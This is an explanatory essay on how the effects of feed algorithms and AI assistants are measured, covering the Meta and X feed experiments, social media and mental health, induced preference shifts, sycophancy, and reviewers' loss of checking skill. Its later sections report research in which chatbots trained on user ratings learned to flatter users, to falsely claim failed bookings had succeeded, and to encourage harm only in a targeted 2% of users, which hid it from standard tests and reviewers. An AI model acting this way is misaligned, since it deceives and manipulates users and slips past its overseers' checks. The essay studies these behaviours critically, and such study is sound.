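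A system can affect people who don't use it. Writers may adapt to the ranking, as Milli and colleagues suggested, and that changes what everyone reads. Journalists and politicians also carry material from a platform into newspapers and parliaments. About 21% of American adults use X, but Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that it can set the agenda for many who don't. An experiment on individual users can't measure these effects, because both of its groups live in the same country and follow the same news.

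When a system succeeds commercially, few non-users are left to compare with its users. The share of American adults who use social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*. In 2005 a researcher could have matched almost any user with a similar non-user, but by 2019 the remaining non-users probably differed from users in age, income and temperament.

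This difference is a worse problem than a small sample. If the remaining non-users are 0.3 SD less distressed for reasons unrelated to the system, a comparison with users will show a "harm" of 0.3 SD even if the system does nothing. That error is fifteen times the effect in the example, and surveying more people does not reduce it. Researchers also lack the earlier answers that make small experiments possible, because nobody surveyed most users before they joined.

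An outside researcher can still take the system away from some people, as most of the recent experiments do. The company could keep a holdout group of users who go without the system for a long time, and compare them with other users to measure its effects.

### Switching the algorithm off: the Meta experiments of 2020

In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics on experiments with its own platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with chronological ones from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the ranked feed. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

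The switch to the chronological feed greatly changed how people used the platforms. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that volunteers with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The switch therefore cut their time by about a fifth. On Facebook, it increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and cut uncivil posts by 43%.

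It did not significantly change affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The same project found no effect on polarisation from removing reshared posts, or from reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, also found no detectable effect from removing political advertisements for six weeks.

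These large experiments are good evidence against large, quick effects, but much weaker evidence about small or slow ones. If the 23,000 Facebook users were evenly divided, the simple formula gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.037 SD, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Adjusting for earlier answers would raise these chances.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, suggested that attitudes may not have changed because three months was too short, the platforms had already been around for a long time, and people have other sources of information. Iyer (2023) adds in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that volunteers with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. These volunteers also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some were swapping one ranked feed for another.

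The control group's feed changed during the experiment as well. After the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a different set of Meta's data to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that gap may have come from the temporary measures rather than Facebook's normal ranking. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and their periods don't match exactly, so the size of that part is unknown.

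Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, which guards against researchers choosing their analysis after seeing the results. Platforms have no such practice for changes to their algorithms, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

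Guess described the relevant data as "locked up inside the platforms themselves", and outsiders can get them only by working with the companies or around them. The academics who worked with Meta had the final say over what they published, and Wagner judged the studies rigorous. But he also thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Working without the companies has become harder. Bagchi and colleagues point out that X and Reddit have cut back access to their data, and that Facebook had not updated the dataset they used since 2022.

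### Switching the algorithm on: the X experiment of 2023

All these experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for some time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also did the reverse. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed each person was using. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they mostly or always did, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

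Some participants therefore switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and others did the reverse. The researchers compared each group with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (1,206 people who started on the chronological feed) | Effect of switching it off (3,759 people who started on the ranked feed) |
|---|---|---|
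| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 SD | +0.01 SD |

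Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative but did not change their party loyalties. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects at the 5% level. The reported uncertainty implies that the true effect of switching it off on the combined attitudes lies roughly between −0.03 and +0.06 SD. This range excludes a full reversal of −0.12 SD, but not a small one of −0.02 SD.

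Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithmic feed showed 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists (+0.18 SD), whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Among participants who let the researchers record their feeds, those who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never had. People who switched the algorithm off did not change whom they followed.

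An algorithm that works through such choices can have a large effect that a switch-off experiment misses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that activists write 10% of the posts a person reads, and the algorithm raises this to 20%. Of the 10 added points, 2 are posts that the algorithm inserts and 8 come from accounts that the person has started to follow. Switching to a chronological feed removes only the 2 points, so an experiment that compares this person with someone who kept the algorithm finds a difference of 2 points, although the algorithm caused 10. The experiment measures the effect of turning the algorithm off now, which a regulator may want to know, but not the effect that the algorithm has already had.

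The Meta results fit this account, as do some experiments in which people left a platform entirely, losing the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving reduced support for Trump, though that effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

Persistence is still an inference, because the experiment never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The starting groups also differed. The 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, since X showed everyone the ranked feed by default. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for differences in age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that an unmeasured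 trait, such as a desire for control, could have led people both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to the ranked one. In that case, the algorithm may have had no effect on the default users that switching it off could reverse. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for a group of people and later switch it off for a random half of them.

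Outside experts who commented for Science Media Centre Spain called the study rigorous, but two of them noted that seven weeks is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades over years of use. The direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023, since the same kind of ranking could favour different views in another country or under another owner.

### Social media and mental health: twenty years of slow attribution

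Researchers have long tried to establish whether social media harms young people's mental health, a question that tests whether they can pin a diffuse, delayed harm on a cause. Some of the strongest evidence comes from the brief period when colleges without Facebook could still serve as a comparison group. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges one after another before admitting the general public in 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates on which colleges got access with a long-running survey of student health.

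Their method compares changes between colleges. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30% of students report symptoms of depression at two colleges. A year later the figure is 33% at the college that got Facebook and 31% at the one still waiting for it. Because the rate rose at both, the method estimates Facebook's effect as only the extra 2 points. This assumes that the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

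Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened students' mental health and made them more likely to say that poor mental health had damaged their academic work. Further tests suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The study compared colleges, so its estimates apply to everyone on a campus, including students who never joined Facebook. This is an advantage when a harm can spread beyond users. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* instead reported the effect as 7% more depression and 20% more anxiety among students with an account.

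The study appeared 18 years after Facebook's launch, and one objection is that the early site differed from today's platforms. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the Facebook of those years had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people nevertheless cited the study. The part about comparison with peers may carry over to today's platforms, which give users far more to compare themselves with. The study can't show the effects of ranking, because the early site had no feed to rank. It also covers college students, while much of the public argument is about younger teenagers.

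To measure the effects of current platforms, researchers have to ask people to stop using them. The largest such experiment had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, a random subset of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported that deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online. The mental health results appeared in a working paper in April 2025. A widely shared post on X called them "shocking", while Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) said the study had found little evidence of harm. Reason also noted that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta.

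Readers can disagree this sharply about the same result partly because they are asking different questions. A small average improvement is little reason for any one person to quit, but across hundreds of millions of users it could matter a great deal. The experiment also can't settle the effects of long use. It took adults who were used to the platform off it for six weeks, while their friends stayed on. People whose social life runs through Facebook may lose something by leaving alone that they would not lose if everybody left together, so an experiment like this could understate the harm. It could also overstate the harm if the people who volunteer to quit are those who expect to feel better.

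Pooling many experiments should make small effects easier to detect, but one attempt to do this for social media is disputed. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of social media experiments that pointed to no effect on mental health. Jonathan Haidt, who argues that social media has damaged a generation of teenagers, and his colleague Zach Rausch responded in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. They listed five kinds of error that they said all pushed the result towards zero. Jané (2024), in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*, accepted some of their points but argued that they had misunderstood how meta-analysis works.

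The result of pooling experiments can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Suppose, as an invented example, that four experiments lasting a few days find no effect and two lasting several weeks find an improvement of 0.15 SD. If all six count equally, the average is 0.05 SD. An analyst who thinks a few days are too short to show anything will report 0.15 SD, and one who suspects that people in the longer experiments guessed the purpose may trust neither number. More data of the same kind won't settle this, because the analysts disagree about which experiments measure the right thing.

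By 2025 the debate also covered who funds the research and how researchers combine their data. Critics of the psychologists Andrew Przybylski and Matti Vuorre, who have published three sceptical papers since 2023, accused them of combining data that were not comparable and questioned whether Facebook had influenced the research design. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that the critics' case lacked "elements of genuine scientific inquiry" and that too much of the debate came from Netflix, Substack and popular books. The companies' control of the data makes such disputes hard to settle. Large studies usually need a company's cooperation, which gives critics a reason to distrust them when they find no effect, and independent studies are often too small to detect an effect of 0.02 SD. Courts and legislatures have begun to act while researchers still disagree.

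## When the system changes the preferences it is judged by

In the experiments on Meta's platforms and X, researchers asked participants how they felt before and after a change, and assumed that an answer meant the same thing both times. An AI system can break this assumption by changing what people want or approve of, which is called an induced preference shift. This may have happened in the X experiment, since people who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists.

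If the shift is harmful, it also damages people's ability to notice the harm. A user who has learned from an assistant to expect praise will give that assistant good ratings, and the developer will see those ratings and find no reason to change anything.

### A model in which the judge can change

The usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total score. The reward function represents what people want, and it never changes.

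Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states.
- Θ is the set of standards that the person might hold. Each standard θ covers anything that affects the person's judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
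- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person who holds standard θ, leads to state s′ and standard θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person with standard θ gives to that step.

This model differs from the usual one in T, which lets an action change the standard the person holds next. The same step can then score well by one standard and badly by another. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold. In that case, someone has to decide which standard counts before any policy can be called the best.

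In one of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He would at first score them −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores them +100. A system that maximises the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

The same thing can happen with an assistant that gives advice. Suppose a user talks to it for ten rounds, and in each round the assistant gives either accurate advice or flattery. Accurate advice leaves the user's original standard for judging the assistant unchanged, but a single round of flattery changes it permanently. The scores below are made up.

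| Score per round | Accurate advice | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| By the original standard | 1 | 0.2 |
| By the shifted standard | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The next table compares an assistant that always gives accurate advice with one that always flatters.

| Round | Accurate advice, total so far | Flattery, total so far by the user's standard at the time | Flattery, total so far by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
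| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.7 | 2.0 |

Over ten rounds, flattery earns 13.7 points and accurate advice earns 10. By the user's original standard, flattery earns only 2. The user is unhappy in the first round and satisfied in the other nine, so a developer looking at the ratings would conclude that the flattering assistant started slowly and then did very well.

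Flattery scores lower over one or two rounds but higher over three or more. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases with two standards and a shift that cannot reverse. If the average score after the shift is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises the scores given at the time will cause the shift, provided it plans far enough ahead. In this example, the average is 1.5 after the shift and at best 1 without it.

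A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but doesn't make a system safe. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. In the example, an assistant that plans one round at a time gives accurate advice to a new user but flatters a user whose standard has already shifted, because flattery then scores 1.5 and accurate advice 0.5.

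### Whose standard should count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to this question. The table applies each to the example, assuming that the user's standard would have stayed the same without an assistant and that having no assistant scores 0 by either standard.

| Standard that counts | Choice in the example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The one held at each moment | Flattery, 13.7 to 10 | The system gains by changing people whenever this raises later scores |
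| The one held at the end | Flattery, 15 to 10 | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even over a single round |
| The one held at the start | Accurate advice, 10 to 2 | The system entrenches views that the person might have outgrown |
| The ones the person would have held without the system | Accurate advice, 10 to 2 | The system gets no credit for helping people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
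| The one held at each moment, with any behaviour that alters the person's natural course ruled out | Accurate advice, because the rule forbids flattery | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| The current one, one round at a time | Accurate advice, 1 to 0.2 | The system cannot plan, and can still choose clickbait |
| One that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
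| All of them, with any behaviour ruled out that some standard rates below having no system | Cannot decide | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Judging a system by a person's starting preferences can still lead to harm, even though a system that ignores later changes seems to have no reason to cause them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his starting preferences would urge him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then goes on encouraging them. Periodically updating the system's record of his preferences may not help, because a person whose preferences have already shifted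 will confirm the shifted ones.

The last row, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious. A behaviour passes only if its result is at least as good as having no system by every standard the person could come to hold. The system may then choose any passing behaviour that no other passing behaviour beats by every standard. In the example, flattery scores 2 and 15 by the two standards and accurate advice scores 10 and 5, so both pass and neither beats the other. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

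They also argue that existing training methods already use one of these standards, usually without anyone having discussed the choice. Recommenders that learn by trial and error from clicks use the standard held at each moment, since a click reflects the user's preferences at that time. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to using the standard held at the end, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. These matches are approximate. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

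### How a learning system finds the incentive

A system can change its users' preferences without its developers intending it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them until they are easier to predict, though its developers want only the first.

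Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learning method would never find it, no matter how long it trained. For example, a feed that learns only from the next click cannot learn how today's post affects the user next month. The researchers built a small game to find out when such incentives stop being hidden. In each round, a learner cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

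| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learners to care only about the current round, so they should defect, and simple ones did.

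The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only for the present round, but large populations often learned to cooperate, because learners that had been cooperating scored better at selection and were copied. One common learning method also learned to cooperate in three out of five runs without any selection. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it means the learner accepts a loss now for a better position later, as the flattering assistant does in round 1.

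Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Moderate users can leave such a service while others stay, and the simulated service usually ended up with one type of user. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so they showed only that selection can speed it up. They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked in the game, with some exceptions in small populations, but not in the news service.

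A company that runs several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best quarterly figures is selecting in a similar way. Training a system only on immediate reactions therefore does not guarantee that the final product will be short-sighted.

In 2022 Micah Carroll and three co-authors studied the same incentive in recommender systems that plan for long-term engagement. They proposed judging a recommender by the preferences its users would have developed without it, which is the fourth of the eight rules in the table.

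Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommenders to chatbots. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained for safety, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four of their settings:

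- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked to hear encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
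- Users raised political topics. The model learned to agree strongly with whatever they believed, however extreme.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encouraged only them, giving everyone else suitable advice. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations from such a system has a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

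The remedies tested worked only in part. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking model from lying about its bookings, but the booking model then steered more users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

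The users were all simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward harmful answers. In three of the settings, the users' standards never change, and the model finds those whose ratings already reward bad advice. Standards shift only in the setting with undecided users, where those who take the harmful step enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. Their attempts to train over longer conversations were too unstable to show any extra harm. The study is therefore good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to find exploitable people, but it provides little evidence about how people's standards change over months.

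OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was trained partly on users' ratings, flattered people in general, and the company noticed within days. A model that flattered only one user in fifty would have been much harder to catch.

### What users of real assistants approve of

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

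Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that endorsed their actions or disapproved of them.

| Outcome, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Endorsing assistant compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −0.49 |
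| Rated quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the assistant again | +0.61 |

People preferred the sycophantic assistant, which left them less willing to make up after a conflict. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In an experiment with imagined conflicts, some participants were told that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

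The experiments had no neutral assistant, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval, which people dislike and which made them less sure of themselves. The results also come from a single conversation and measure people's intentions rather than their actions.

In the worked example, flattery is unpopular at first and benefits the system only if it plans ahead, but Cheng's participants liked flattery from the start. If that is typical, a developer that trains on ratings will get a flattering model even if the model doesn't plan ahead, and the rule of looking one round at a time will not prevent it. One conversation cannot show whether users' standards then shift as well. But people did come away more convinced that they were right, and such people may judge a critical answer more harshly next time.

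Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgments to the assistant, and that the user would hand over personal decisions or actions. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges, and the users appeared to send them almost unchanged.

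The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. All these risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. At an assumed 10 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 5,000 severe cases daily.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe risks became more common over the period, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new Claude models around then, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them, because the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

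For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk also received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts human ratings and which developers use to score answers during training. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

High ratings do not prove that users misjudged their own interests. As Sharma and colleagues point out, some people may simply want to defer to an assistant. The classifiers measure only the risk of harm, because a single transcript rarely shows what happened next. In a few transcripts, though, users who had sent messages written by Claude came back and said they regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Those users had noticed that the message did not match their own values. Users whose values had shifted to match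 the message would have had no such regret to report.

### Opinions that shift while people write

An assistant can change people's views even when they haven't asked for advice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues from 2023, in which writing with a language model that favoured one side of an issue shifted people's own views on policy. A user of such a tool may never see an argument, only a suggested sentence that is quicker to accept than to rewrite. The experiment does not show how long the shift lasts or whether it grows with daily use.

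Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also modelled what happens when everyone has a personal assistant for a long time. In their model the user's values are V, the assistant's record of those values is M, and the values that would best suit current conditions are E. At every step, three things happen:

- The assistant updates its record, so M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V.
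- The assistant influences the user, so V moves a fraction α of the way towards M.
- The user learns from experience, so V moves a fraction w of the way towards E.

The full model adds random changes and the influence of other people. Without those, and with conditions that change at a steady speed v, the user's values settle at a fixed distance behind E:

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, a user without an assistant (α = 0) trails conditions by 0.1. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the user trails by 0.5, five times as far. The assistant holds the user back because it keeps acting on an out-of-date record, even though it has no agenda of its own. If it updates that record ten times as fast (λ = 0.5), the distance falls to 0.14.

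The user would have little reason to complain. In the model, people use an assistant more when it closely matches their own values, whether or not those values still suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Many people would dispute the model's assumption that some set of values suits each moment best, and nobody has measured α or λ for a real assistant. The model is useful for showing that an assistant can do harm by preserving a person's values as well as by changing them.

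### Telling good influence from bad

Any advice, including advice from AI, can change what people want, sometimes for the better. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A rule against AI causing any change in preferences would forbid this. Krueger and colleagues say they want only to remove the system's incentive to cause change, not to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

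The dynamic-reward model cannot separate the two kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's case also fit stories in which the influence seems desirable. Those stories differ from Bob's in how the preferences change, which the model leaves out.

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Premise one* (2023) that human values are malleable. The series it belongs to goes on to argue that whether a change of values is legitimate depends on the process that produced it. It compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Daniel chose the process and could have stopped at any point, whereas Elsa could not. Finley's case falls somewhere in between,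 because the love of jazz comes from a recommender that keeps showing videos about it.

By this criterion, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it. One drawback is that this would also rule out a button that made everyone in the world peaceful overnight. The criterion counts against preserving people's values as they are, as well as against manipulating them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, makes the same argument and concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The assistant with the outdated record prevents a legitimate change.

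Flattery is a hard case for this criterion. Users can stop at any time, but they can steer a process only if they know it is happening, and Cheng's participants mistook flattery for objectivity.

Developers can partly test whether an assistant responds to the facts or to the person asking. The simplest test needs no human participants. A developer describes the same quarrel to the assistant twice, once from each side, and asks who was in the wrong. The answers should be compatible if the assistant is responding to the facts. An assistant that tells both people they were right is responding to whoever asks, and any change it causes in them has little to do with the merits of their case.

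A longer experiment could measure the shift in preferences. Researchers would randomly assign people to an accurate assistant or a flattering one, and ask everyone to rate the same sample answers at the start and again after six months. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the ratings comes from the people rating them. In the worked example, ratings of a flattering sample would rise from 0.2 to 1.5 among people using the flattering assistant and stay at 0.2 among the others. Cheng's single conversations and Sharma's single transcripts could not show this change.

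That experiment would detect a shift but not show whether it was legitimate. To test that, researchers could tell participants how the assistant had behaved and why, then ask whether they stood by their new views. People persuaded by a good argument can usually learn how they were persuaded and still hold their new view. This explanation would go further than labeling the text as AI-written, which made no difference to how far Cheng's participants were swayed.

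People may endorse a change only because it has altered what they endorse. For example, when users defend a model that its developer has withdrawn, the model may have served them well, or it may have changed what they wanted. Researchers can get a point of comparison by asking people, before they start using an assistant, which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would want to be warned about. If their later views conflict with those answers, the earlier answers aren't necessarily right, since people learn. But developers could use the conflicts to identify which users and topics to examine, which they couldn't do from a count of thumbs-up clicks.

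## When people lose the skill needed to check the system

A person can keep the same standards and still get worse at applying them. An editor who lets an AI system write first drafts may care about accuracy as much as ever but, after a few years, spot fewer mistakes. Evaluative skill is the ability to judge the quality of a system's output without its help. People build and keep this skill mostly by doing the work themselves, so they lose practice when a system does it for them.

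Organisations usually count only the errors that somebody catches. When reviewers lose skill, they catch fewer errors, so the recorded number falls and hides the fact that the checking has got worse.

### How records can improve while results get worse

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI system errs in 5% of cases and that reviewers catch 80% of its errors. They record errors in 4% of cases and miss errors in another 1%. Over five years, the developers reduce the system's error rate to 3%. Meanwhile the reviewers, who now do little of the work themselves, lose a tenth of their catch rate each year.

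| Year | System's error rate | Share of errors caught | Recorded errors | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 80% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 72% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 65% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 58% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 52% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 47% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

By year 5 the reviewers catch only 47% of errors (80% × 0.9⁵). Recorded errors have fallen by about two-thirds, while undetected errors have risen by more than half. If the reviewers had kept their skill, the improved system would have cut undetected errors to 0.6%.

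A manager who reads these records has no reason to worry. If she assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of errors, she will estimate that about 0.35% of cases contain an undetected error, less than a quarter of the true figure. The decline may also reinforce itself, because a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a year catches 40 errors at the start and 14 by year 5, and so gets much less practice at recognising them.

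The result depends on the assumed loss of a tenth a year. If the catch rate fell to 70% and stayed there, undetected errors would drop to 0.9% by year 5, because the system's improvement would outweigh the reviewers' decline.

Researchers have studied three kinds of skill loss that are easy to confuse. People may fail to learn a skill because AI does the practice for them, lose a skill they already had, or lose the ability to judge whether an AI system's output is good. The third kind matters most for correction, and researchers have tested it least.

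### Failing to learn

Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and two co-authors ran a 12-week experiment with more than 200 students in chess clubs. Everyone trained on the same app, described on the researchers' page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. At important moments in a game, the app told students that a best move existed without revealing it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move on demand.

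Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for students who had it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton's business journal, the gap remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks later. Students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three to four moves. Strong players overused it too, and those who played for enjoyment did so somewhat less.

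The loss came mostly from positions that were hard for a student but within reach, where effort teaches the most. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, which may account for part of the gap. Both groups had AI tips, so the experiment measured the effect of the button and doesn't show whether students would have learned more with no AI.

Programmers may face a similar problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a small randomised trial of professionals that Shen and Tamkin ran for Anthropic in 2026. It reports that participants with AI did worse on a quiz, and that how much worse depended on how they had used it. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who used it well may simply have been more interested in learning.

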